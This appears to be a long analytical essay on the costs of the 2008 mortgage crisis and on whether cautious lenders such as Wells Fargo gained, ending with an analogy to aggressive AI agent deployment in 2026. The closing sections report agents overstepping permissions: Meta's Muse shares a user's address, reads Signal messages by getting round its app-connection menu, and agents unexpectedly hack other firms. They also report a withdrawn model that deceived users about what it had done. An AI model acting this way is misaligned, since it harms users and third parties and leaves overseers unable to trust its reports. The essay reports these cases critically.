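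All these figures assume that output would return to its old path by the early 2020s. If output instead grew as slowly as professional forecasters expected, the loss would be $9.9 trillion to $25.2 trillion by 2023. GAO gives a range from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion, and near the lower end it cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $5.7 trillion by 2018. That estimate is lower partly because it compares actual output with potential output that the crisis had already reduced, so it leaves out some of the lasting damage.

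The crisis may not have caused the whole shortfall. Some of the output before 2007 depended on the lending boom, including the short-lived local jobs that Di Maggio and Kermani found. An estimate that starts from the 2007 level includes the loss of those jobs in the cost of the crash, although they might not have existed without the boom. Atkinson and colleagues reply that national output had not grown unusually fast in the 2000s. Their reply is fair for the country as a whole, but less so for places where the boom was strongest.

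Even the lowest of these estimates is far larger than the cost of the rescues. Lucas's $498 billion estimate of that cost is about 8% of a $6 trillion loss and less than 4% of a $14 trillion loss. Arguments about whether the bailouts made money therefore concern a small part of the damage. Without the rescues, the loss of output might have been greater.

### How much fell on bystanders

The risk-takers were mainly the lenders' managers and shareholders. Investors in the bonds and the firms' creditors dealt with them willingly, though many relied on credit ratings that turned out to be wrong. Borrowers are harder to classify, because some knowingly overstated their incomes while others trusted a broker who earned more by selling them a worse loan. Taxpayers, careful banks, the neighbours of foreclosed families and workers outside the mortgage business were bystanders.

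The known losses of shareholders and investors are small compared with the lost output. Fannie Mae's $65 billion and the $420 billion lost on CDOs total $485 billion, about a twelfth of the lowest estimate of lost output. The true losses were much larger, because this total leaves out the shareholders of Citigroup, Lehman and Bear Stearns, and most mortgage bonds outside CDOs. Some of the lost output would also have been profit for the same investors. But their losses would have had to reach $6 trillion to match even the lowest output estimate.

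Bystanders therefore probably bore most of the cost. The figures are too incomplete to give a percentage, and an average loss per household shows little about how losses varied between households. A family with secure jobs and no plans to move may have lost very little, while a worker who spent a year unemployed may have lost far more than the average.

Many bystanders lived outside the United States. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that output in the rest of the world fell $8.1 trillion short of its earlier trend by 2012. They leave this out of their total because they can't tell how much of it the American crisis caused.

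## Whether the cautious lenders were vindicated

The crash also hurt lenders that had stayed out of the worst of the boom, through falling house prices, the recession and charges to refill the deposit-insurance fund. Their caution was vindicated only if they ended up ahead of the lenders that joined in. We can check this in four ways: whether the firm survived as an independent company, what its shareholders earned from about 2002 to 2012, whether it won back the customers it had turned away, and what happened to people who urged caution inside aggressive firms.

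Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase, Toronto-Dominion and Hudson City, a New Jersey savings bank, came out of the crash with a reputation for care, unlike Countrywide and Washington Mutual. Wells Fargo deserves the closest look because it put a figure on the business it gave up.

### The mortgages Wells Fargo refused and the ones it sold

Wells Fargo (2008) estimated in its annual report for 2007 that it had lost 2 to 4 points of mortgage market share between 2004 and 2006. It had refused to make loans whose balance could grow over time, and it says it was stricter than its rivals with weaker borrowers. These choices reduced its lending by $60 billion to $120 billion in 2006 alone.

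The bank made about $293 billion of mortgages that year, so the loans it didn't make were equal to between a fifth and two fifths of that amount. At the 1.5% that Washington Mutual earned when it sold subprime loans, they would have brought in between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion before tax. That was a large sum, but the bank could afford to give it up, since its profit after tax in 2006 was $8.4 billion.

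Wells Fargo published the estimate after the crash had begun, when losing business made a lender look prudent. One customer's recollection slightly supports the estimate. In *Wells Fargo*, a column for Fortune, Lashinsky (2007) recalls asking the bank in 2004 for a mortgage with a rate fixed for five years. He found its offer uncompetitive and borrowed from JPMorgan instead. He did not consider the loan especially risky, so Wells Fargo may have lost some safe customers as well as risky ones.

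Other evidence counts against Wells Fargo's reputation for caution. *Wells Fargo Visits the Confessional* (Calculated Risk, 2007) reported that the bank set aside $1.4 billion in November 2007 for losses on home-equity loans. The bank had acquired many of these loans through brokers and other lenders, sometimes without full proof of income, and it put $11.9 billion of them into a portfolio to run down. The provision equalled about 12% of that portfolio. The bank admitted in its annual report, "We should have known better." Its fourth-quarter profit fell 38% from a year earlier, according to HousingWire, but its full-year profit fell only 4%.

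A misleading total of $83 billion also put Wells Fargo at the top of the trade rankings of subprime lenders for 2006. *Wells Fargo and Co-issue Loans* (Calculated Risk, 2007) explains that the total included loans that other investors had bought and for which Wells Fargo had acquired only the right to collect the payments. When the bank stopped counting these loans, its reported subprime lending fell from $23 billion in the third quarter to $7.4 billion in the fourth. Four quarters at the lower rate would total about $30 billion, or 5% of the subprime market instead of 14%. The true figure for 2006 was probably somewhat higher, because the market was already slowing by the fourth quarter.

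The most serious evidence came out in August 2018, when Wells Fargo agreed to pay a civil penalty of $2.09 billion. According to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees To Pay $2.09 Billion Penalty*, the bank set out in 2005 to double its subprime and Alt-A lending and loosened its rules for loans on which borrowers simply state their income. Fortune (2018) reports that the campaign was called "Courageous Underwriting".

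Wells Fargo compared a sample of these loans with the borrowers' tax records. For more than 70% of them, the stated income differed from the tax return by over 20%, and for nearly half of the loans it tested, its analysts could find no plausible explanation. The government alleged that the bank kept many such loans out of its own portfolio while selling at least 73,539 of them to investors without disclosing the results. Nearly half of the loans it sold defaulted.

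Wells Fargo admitted no liability, and banks sometimes settle weak cases to end them. But the allegations are hard to reconcile with what its chairman, Dick Kovacevich, told the Wall Street Journal in 2007. According to Lashinsky, Kovacevich condemned stated-income loans and said the bank had lost market share by avoiding them. In its annual report, the bank made the narrower claim that it had offered these loans in very few cases to borrowers below certain credit scores.

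If the average loan was $200,000, the 73,539 loans came to about $15 billion over three years, far less than the lending the bank says it turned down. So Wells Fargo was probably more careful than Countrywide overall. But it seems to have been most careful with loans it meant to keep. Selling loans it had reason to distrust would plainly be defection.

Wells Fargo was not cautious in everything, either. In its report for 2009, the bank said that its average customer household had 5.95 of its products, excluding households gained by buying the bank Wachovia, and that it wanted to reach eight (Wells Fargo, 2010). Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. This became a scandal in 2016, and the Federal Reserve later capped the bank's size.

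### Survival and shareholder returns

Countrywide and Washington Mutual did not survive 2008 as independent companies. Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America. In September, regulators closed Washington Mutual and sold its banking business to JPMorgan, leaving Washington Mutual's shareholders with almost nothing. Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Toronto-Dominion all survived, although the two American banks each took $25 billion from the government in October. The Treasury had pressed the largest banks to accept the money whether or not they wanted it.

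The table compares the banks' shareholder returns, including dividends, with returns on bank or financial shares and on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The figures come from the banks' reports to shareholders, mainly the 2012 reports of Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. The ten-year figures for Wells Fargo and its two comparison indexes are approximate.

| Bank and period | The bank | Bank or financial shares | S&P 500 |
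|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, end of 2002 to end of 2012 | +96% | −9% | +97% |
| Wells Fargo, end of 2007 to end of 2012 | +30% | −35% | +9% |
| JPMorgan, July 2004 to end of 2012 | +42% | −30% | +49% |
| JPMorgan, July 2004 to end of 2014 | +113% | +10% | +125% |

Both banks did far better than their industry. Wells Fargo also beat the S&P 500 in the five years after 2007, but over the longer periods in the table neither bank beat the market. An investor who in 2002 had foreseen trouble in banking would have done about as well by avoiding banks as by picking a careful one.

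The reward also came late. By the end of 2007, $100 invested in Wells Fargo five years earlier had grown to $151, compared with about $140 in the index of bank shares, which had already fallen sharply that year, and about $180 in the S&P 500. Almost all of Wells Fargo's lead over other banks came in the next five years. A shareholder who judged the bank before the crash would have seen little benefit from its caution.

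JPMorgan is a weaker example of a cautious lender than Wells Fargo, since some of its later mortgage settlements concerned its own business. Its shares gained no more than other financial shares in 2013 and 2014. JPMorgan's letter to shareholders for 2014 attributes the stock's poor performance over the previous five years to legal and regulatory costs. Many of those costs came from rivals the bank had bought.

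Toronto-Dominion decided in 2005 to leave the market for complex credit products, including CDOs. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, later said he did not think a bank should sell things its leaders could not understand. The bank's share price more than doubled between the end of 2002 and the end of 2012, but the starting date makes the gain look larger because it comes just after heavy losses on loans to telecoms companies. Canada's other large banks also came through the crisis, including some that had been in the business Clark left, so Canadian regulation and mortgage insurance may explain more of the result than his decision does.

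Hudson City came through 2008 well but ran into trouble later. It lent to well-off borrowers who made large down payments, kept the loans, and turned down government capital. But it had funded many of these mortgages with long-term debt at fixed interest rates. When rates fell after the crash, its customers refinanced, while the bank kept paying the old rates on its own debt. It reported a large loss in 2011 after paying to get out of some of that debt early. In August 2012 it agreed to sell itself to M&T Bank for about $7 a share, roughly half its share price at the end of 2006.

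Hudson City avoided bad borrowers but took the risk that interest rates would fall and stay low. Government policies to revive the economy after other lenders' losses made that risk much worse. A shareholder who bought its stock in 2006 as a refuge from the mortgage boom lost money.

### What the survivors gained by buying failed rivals

Wells Fargo won back far more of the mortgage market than it had given up. By the end of 2007 it was collecting payments on $1.53 trillion of mortgages, more than Countrywide's $1.48 trillion, according to HousingWire. It made one in four American mortgages in 2009 and almost one in three in 2012.

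Part of this growth came from buying Wachovia, a large bank in North Carolina that was close to failure in September 2008. Citigroup had already arranged to buy Wachovia's banking business with help from the FDIC, but Wells Fargo offered more and asked for no help. The purchase more than doubled Wells Fargo's assets, from $575 billion at the end of 2007 to $1.31 trillion a year later, and gave it branches across the eastern states. Wells Fargo estimated that combining the two banks would cost less than $5 billion, a third below its first forecast.

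Wells Fargo also acquired a large portfolio of Wachovia's "Pick-a-Payment" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due. Its report for 2009 describes them as a product the bank "has not offered and will not offer". Wells Fargo held the loans at a lower value than Wachovia had, because it wrote down Wachovia's assets at the time of the merger. It could therefore forgive part of what some borrowers owed and still lose less than it had first expected.

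The gain looks smaller for shareholders. Wells Fargo's yearly profit rose 135% between 2007 and 2012, from $8.1 billion to $18.9 billion, and its managers ended up running a bank more than twice as large. But profit per share rose only 41%, from $2.38 to $3.36, or about 7% a year, because the bank had issued so many new shares, some to pay for Wachovia and others to strengthen its capital and repay the government. Its return on equity fell from 17% to 13%.

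JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in March 2008, in a deal that involved the Federal Reserve, and Washington Mutual six months later. It gained an investment bank's business and a large branch network cheaply, but it also became responsible for what the two firms had sold. Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, wrote in his letter for 2013 that a significant portion of the mortgage cases the bank was settling had arisen at those two firms. Business Insider put the legal costs at $19 billion, which probably includes some cases from JPMorgan's own business. For comparison, JPMorgan earned $21.8 billion in 2014.

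"No, we would not do something like Bear Stearns again," Dimon told shareholders. If other strong banks draw the same conclusion, caution becomes less profitable. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a bank copies its rivals' risks when a shared rescue is worth more to it than the chance to buy a failed rival cheaply. That chance is worth less when the buyer has to pay fines for the rival's past conduct. JPMorgan did buy another troubled bank, however. In 2023 Dimon helped arrange $30 billion of support for First Republic from eleven large lenders, according to Kitco's *JPMorgan's Dimon says US banking turmoil not over, sees long repercussions* (2023). When First Republic failed anyway, JPMorgan bought it, and this time the FDIC agreed to share losses on many of its loans.

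Bank of America left subprime lending in 2001, but later acquisitions erased whatever its shareholders had gained from that decision. In 2008 it bought Countrywide and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. Its share price fell from about $53 at the end of 2006 to less than $12 at the end of 2012. In 2014 it reached a $16.65 billion settlement with the Justice Department, mostly over mortgages and bonds from the two firms.

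### Whether rescues favoured the rescued

If the government rescues weak banks, a careful bank may never get the customers it was waiting for. A rescued bank might even end up stronger, because depositors and lenders now believe the government will back it.

Berger and Roman (2015), in *Did TARP Banks Get Competitive Advantages?*, tested this for the programme that put government capital into 709 American banking organizations. They compared how banks that received the money changed after 2008 with how other banks changed over the same period. This method removes lasting differences between the two groups, as well as shocks that hit both equally. A draft from 2013 gives the details: it covers 7,323 banks from 2005 to 2012 and measures two things. One is a bank's share of assets in its local markets. The other is its market power, defined as

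(price − marginal cost) / price,

where the price is the bank's revenue per dollar of assets and the marginal cost is the cost of adding one more dollar of assets. A bank with no power over its prices would score zero.

The recipients' local market share rose by 0.45 percentage points relative to other banks, compared with an average share of 4.9%. Their market power rose by 0.039, compared with an average of 0.051. CFA Institute (2016) gives the published results as increases of 9% in market share and 75% in market power. The 75% figure is so large partly because average market power was close to zero. Most of the gain in market power came from lower costs, which suggests that depositors and other lenders accepted less interest from banks they now thought safe.

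Berger and Roman found that most or all of the advantage went to banks that repaid the government by the end of 2010, fewer than a fifth of the recipients. This complicates the idea that the programme rewarded recklessness, because the capital was meant for healthy banks, and those that could repay early were probably among the healthiest. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both received capital and repaid it early. The results stayed much the same without the eight large banks that the government had required to take part, so they do not explain the advantage.

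Strong banks might have gained customers after 2008 even without government money, so the economists matched recipients to similar banks outside the programme. They also used political connections, such as a local member of Congress on a relevant committee, to isolate differences in who got the money that had little to do with a bank's strength. In that test, only the early repayers gained. The result for early repayers is less secure than the general one because the economists predicted early repayment partly from local economic growth, which could also have improved a bank's business directly.

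*Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* looks instead at banks that received no support. Those more likely to be rescued charged more for loans and paid depositors a smaller premium for risk, but their loans and deposits grew no faster. Among these banks, at least, the better-protected ones did not take business from the others. The most likely losers from the programme were therefore sound banks that stayed out of it, such as Hudson City.

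Protection can also change how the unprotected banks behave. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used 2003 data to study more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries. They assigned each bank a probability of rescue based on the rating agency Fitch's assessment of how likely it was to receive outside support. They then measured the protected competition each bank faced by multiplying each rival's market share by that rival's probability of rescue and adding up the results. Suppose a bank has two rivals, one with 40% of the market and a certain government rescue, and the other with 30% and a 50% chance of rescue. The bank's protected competition is 40% plus 15%, or 55%.

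Banks facing more competition from protected banks took more risk. A 10-percentage-point increase in that competition was associated with a 0.56-point rise in problem loans, which averaged 2.8% of assets, and a 1.1-point fall in equity, which averaged 9.3% of assets. For an average bank, that fall would raise leverage from about 10.8 to 1 to 12.2 to 1. After allowing for differences between types of bank, such as savings banks and cooperatives, the effects shrank to 0.42 and 0.72 points. The protected banks themselves did not take more risk, unless the state owned them.

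Gropp and colleagues explain this through profit margins. A protected bank borrows cheaply and can offer customers better terms. Its rivals must match those terms, so they earn less and have less to lose by failing. The evidence comes from comparing banks in a single year, and countries that protect many banks differ from others in ways the study could only partly control for. The data also predate the crisis. In 2003 the United States had one of the lowest levels of protected competition in the sample, 28%, and the rescues of 2008 presumably raised it.

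During a lending boom, a careful bank loses customers to rivals with looser standards. After the crash, those rivals may be able to borrow more cheaply than the careful bank because the government backs them. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan largely avoided this second problem because the government backed them too.

### People who urged caution inside aggressive firms

Several people who had warned against the mortgage securities business lost their careers, while Griffin and colleagues found that bankers who had worked in it kept theirs.

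Jeff Kronthal ran Merrill Lynch's mortgage securities business and had kept its CDO holdings small. Merrill dismissed him in July 2006, and its holdings then grew rapidly. At Lehman Brothers, Michael Gelband, the head of bond trading, resisted pressure to take more risk and left in 2007. The firm also moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a government relations job. Ronald Cathcart, the chief risk officer of Washington Mutual, told the Senate investigation that the bank had increasingly shut him out before dismissing him in April 2008, five months before regulators closed it.

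Some critics held lower positions in their firms. Richard Bowen, who warned Citigroup's senior executives about defective mortgages, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had gone from supervising 220 people to supervising two. Eileen Foster investigated fraud at Countrywide and lost her job in September 2008, after Bank of America took over the company. Three years later the Labor Department found that the bank had retaliated against her and ordered it to pay her about $930,000.

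Being right helped a few of them. Merrill's new chief executive rehired Kronthal in late 2007, and Lehman brought Gelband back in June 2008. By then both firms were in deep trouble, and the two men returned to manage losses they had tried to prevent. In the two-bank example, the cautious manager at least collects a steady bonus, but a cautious manager inside the aggressive bank can lose first the job and then the value of any shares.

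These cases are too few to show how often firms punished critics. We know about them because the firms failed or lost heavily and investigators then examined them. Employers may have had other reasons for some of the departures, and several of the accounts come from the people who left. There would be little record of someone who gave the same warning in 2003 and quit after two more years of rising prices. Still, the cases give some support to the Irish bankers who told Peter Nyberg that they could have lost their jobs for arguing for caution.

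A more careful bank could also ignore its internal critics. A Wells Fargo risk employee called the results of the tax-record checks "astounding" and complained that the bank was responding by expanding stated-income lending.

### What it took to last until 2008

A lender that tightened its standards in 2004 had to accept losing mortgage business for about three years before its rivals began to fail. Wells Fargo could do so because it had income that specialist mortgage lenders lacked, from businesses such as credit cards, insurance, business loans and investment management.

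Wells Fargo's estimate implies that its mortgage lending in 2006 was 17% to 29% lower than it could have been. Suppose a specialist lender would have revenue of 100 if it followed the market, and has costs of 80 that it can't easily cut, such as offices, software and experienced staff. If caution reduces its revenue by 17%, its profit falls from 20 to 3. If the reduction is 29%, it loses 9 a year and has to find money to cover the loss until the boom ends, without knowing when that will be. Staying cautious is even harder for a lender that sells its loans, because it can't easily keep its own standards if its buyers are paying for looser ones.

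Stable funding mattered too. At the end of 2007, Wells Fargo financed more than half of its assets with what it called core deposits, mostly customers' everyday accounts, which people tend not to empty in a panic. It was also the only American bank with the top rating from both main agencies. A careful lender that depended on overnight loans could still have been caught in the funding freeze, and would have been unable to buy a failing rival.

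Finally, the owners had to be willing to wait. Wells Fargo earned 19.5% on its equity in 2006, so its shareholders had little reason to demand a change of strategy. A less profitable bank with the same policy would have looked badly run. Its board might have replaced the chief executive, or a faster-growing rival might have used its highly valued shares to buy the bank.

Lenders that abandoned caution before 2008 are not counted among its successes, because nobody remembers them as cautious. Residential Funding was the careful firm in subprime until it tried to win back its customers with no-down-payment loans. Fannie Mae described the danger in 2005 and then took on much riskier loans. Wachovia had a solid reputation as a regional bank until 2006, when it bought Golden West, the California lender whose Pick-a-Payment mortgages helped ruin Wachovia. Golden West's owners sold near the top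 of the market and did much better than Wachovia did.

An invented example shows how much these disappearances can exaggerate the success of caution. Suppose 100 lenders are cautious in 2003, and each year 15% of those remaining either loosen their standards or sell to an aggressive rival. About 44 are still cautious and independent in 2008. If 33 of them go on to do well, anyone who studies the cautious lenders of 2008 will find that three quarters prospered. But a board that chose caution in 2003 had only a one in three chance of staying cautious and independent until 2008 and then doing well.

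## What the case implies for aggressive deployment of AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or buying things. The companies that sell them face a choice much like the one lenders faced in 2004. They can try to win customers by giving agents open-ended goals, wide permissions or light oversight, or they can hold back and risk losing those customers to a rival.

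The cautious alternative is a limited-ambition agent, which pursues a bounded goal by bounded means. Suppose a customer wants to pay less for broadband. This agent reads one bill, compares current offers and shows the customer the cheapest. An aggressively deployed agent has standing access to the customer's email, browser and bank account, and a general instruction to save money. It may find savings the customer would never have looked for, but it may also cancel a contract the customer needs.

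Two consumer agents from autumn 2026 are closer to the aggressive kind. Meta's Muse books, buys and negotiates for its users, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and work around the clock, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch announcement. Both products have some restraints. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, but waits for the user's approval before requesting a refund.

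The comparison concerns the risks that AI agents create for their users and for other people. Whether AI investment is a financial bubble is a separate question. Investors may have paid too much for chips and data centres even if every agent is safe, and a company with no debt could release a dangerous agent.

Five conditions made reckless lending attractive before 2007. The table shows how far each seems to hold for AI agents. The last column is a judgment based on news reports and company documents, because statistics comparable to the bank-by-bank data don't exist yet for agents.

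| Condition | Mortgage lending before 2007 | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains come before losses | Fees on the day of sale, defaults later | Partly: common errors appear within days, rare disasters might not |
| Outsiders can't tell skill from hidden risk | Careful and reckless lenders both reported good years | Largely true of rare or hidden faults |
| Losses fall on others | Bystanders probably bore most of the cost | Partly, depending on contracts and courts |
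| Many fail together | Every lender depended on house prices | Plausible, because many agents share a model |
| Rescue is expected | Creditors of large firms were protected | Little sign of it for harm done by agents |

### Fast growth and early mistakes

In the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reports that Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times between its September launch and mid-November. About a quarter of the people who had set up accounts came back each day. Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions it handles, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). So Meta has gained customers but has not yet shown that they are profitable, whereas a mortgage broker collected a fee on every loan.

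The mistakes also came quickly. One early user let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the user's address and arranged a pickup without the user realizing that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). In October, Meta suspended a feature for sharing chats after researchers opened 6,800 conversations, some containing internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*).

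A bad mortgage made in 2005 could look sound for two years because rising house prices let the borrower sell or refinance. Everyday mistakes by AI agents, such as sending an unwanted visitor to someone's door, mostly show up without that delay.

A company may learn quickly about an agent's common mistakes and still know little about its risk of a rare disaster. Suppose 2.5 million people each give an agent four tasks a day. If one task in a million ends in a serious mistake, about ten will happen each day, and the company will soon hear of them. Now add a 5% chance each year of a single disaster that affects many users at once, perhaps because an attacker finds a way to give orders to all the agents. This agent has a 77% chance of going five years without such a disaster, compared with 95% for a safer agent with a 1% yearly risk. Five quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that an agent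 was the safer kind, even if its maker had collected billions of reports about ordinary tasks.

### What outsiders can check

Meta's employees could not always tell what had gone wrong. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about Muse's behaviour. In one, an employee who used the agent to get weather updates for fishing said it had included the balances of two bank accounts in its usual message. He had never told it anything about his banking, and he feared the figures belonged to someone else.

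Meta replied that many such messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. Both faults produce the same message on the screen, but an invented balance is a nuisance, while a real one means that information is leaking between users' accounts.

Another employee found that Muse had read a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, reproduced this on an Android phone, where Muse used its permission to see notifications, and on an Apple laptop, where it combined screenshots with accessibility tools. In both cases Muse bypassed the menu Meta offers for connecting apps. Meta says that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That may be literally true,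 but the testers thought users might not expect the permissions to work this way.

Meta published a long technical account of the agent's protections, Sheasha (2026), *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. The account is useful, but it comes from a vice-president of Meta, which sells the agent. Foster and Young found that investors need to see a fund manager's positions to tell skill from hidden risk. By the same reasoning, a customer would need independent access to an agent's tests and logs.

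Agents pose a further difficulty if they misreport their own work. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. To its credit, OpenAI caught this fault before release. But a customer who relies on an agent's own account of a finished task may be misled, and a buyer who compares two agents by their reports could easily choose the worse one.

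### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to Paul. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that companies need no industry-wide safety standards because they already want to earn trust and avoid legal risks. If the terms hold up in court, they reduce Meta's legal risk and so weaken one of those incentives.

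The terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. An agent that reads a user's messages also reads what friends and relatives wrote, and Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that their details could end up in its memory. Paul also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have disclosed that their agents unexpectedly hacked other companies. These victims could sue, but they would first have to discover the harm and trace it to a particular agent.

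The law gives some help to people harmed by AI agents. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable if a defect injures someone or destroys their data. But in most American states, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it, which could leave users paying for purchases they didn't intend.

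In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from their policies. Such exclusions give a large company more reason to be careful, because it has to pay its own claims, but a small company may go bankrupt and leave its victims with nothing.

Suppose an aggressive release earns a company an extra $100 million a year but has a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, so the release does more harm than good. But the company still gains if it expects to pay for less than half of the damage. This is the same risk-shifting as in the bank models, except that a rich company like Meta could pay for all of the damage if a court ordered it to, so its incentive to take the risk depends more on the law than on the size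 of its equity.

### Shared models and public rescues

All the Dots agents OpenAI launched in September ran on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A weakness in that model could affect every user at once, much as a fall in house prices affected every mortgage lender. Switching to another developer's model would not entirely remove the danger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

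Insurers worry about this kind of loss in particular. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by a single mistake by an AI provider.

When one bank sold its mortgage bonds in a hurry, the price fell and every other holder lost money. An agent that fails, by contrast, doesn't make a rival's agent work any worse, and its users may move to the rival. A shared model can also be repaired for everyone at once. The evidence so far shows that many agents could fail together, but no incident on that scale has happened yet.

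Of these conditions, rescue has the least support. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for borrowing to buy AI chips, but she soon withdrew the remark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because other developers would replace any that failed.

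That exchange concerned loans for chips and buildings, not compensation for people whom an agent has harmed. It also doesn't settle what would happen in a wider collapse, because Sacks's argument applies to one company failing alone, a case in which Acharya and Yorulmazer's model doesn't predict a rescue either. If hospitals and banks came to depend on a few agents, a government might hesitate to shut down a faulty one, and its maker could count on that hesitation. This is speculation by analogy with the large banks, and there is no sign that such an expectation influenced the launches of 2026.

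### How developers have acted under rivalry

Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest record of a developer changing its promises because of competition. The original 2023 version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

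Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" among AI developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

Charles Prince made a similar argument about buyout loans, but he made it after the losses, while Anthropic explained its decision at the time. The argument is coherent but convenient, since any developer could use it to justify carrying on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. This distrust itself does harm, because a rival has less reason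 to hold back if it doubts that others will.

Some of Anthropic's promises in the new policy depend on its rivals. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it might not delay a model to do so. It promises delays in only two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it says it will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, which is roughly the position a cautious mortgage lender was in in 2005. In April, Anthropic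 (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

OpenAI had earlier reserved a similar freedom in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Countrywide's policy of matching any competitor's mortgage had no such conditions. But the check on overall risk may be easy to pass once a rival has raised that risk, because each further step then seems to add little.

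Anthropic later showed more restraint than its policy required. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

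The six-week training delay probably has little effect on the whole field. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 6% of its length, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

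Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up through the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. Both estimates suggest that one company's restraint would delay these milestones by weeks, but they use the same AI Futures Project model, so they don't confirm each other.

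Wells Fargo estimated how many mortgages it had turned down. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission, but he gives no total, so it is hard to judge how much the company has lost by being cautious.

Amodei also describes a pressure in the opposite direction, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. Prince feared that a bank that refused to make loose loans would lose its bankers, but if Amodei is right, a careful AI developer gains staff. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and he admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

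A company's refusal of one risk is weak evidence about its appetite for others. OpenAI announced on a Monday that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and on the Tuesday it launched Dots using the earlier model, which it described as much better aligned. Citigroup was also cautious about some mortgage risks and not others, but the likeness is only partial because OpenAI used the safer model for its new product.

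### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. It calls for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

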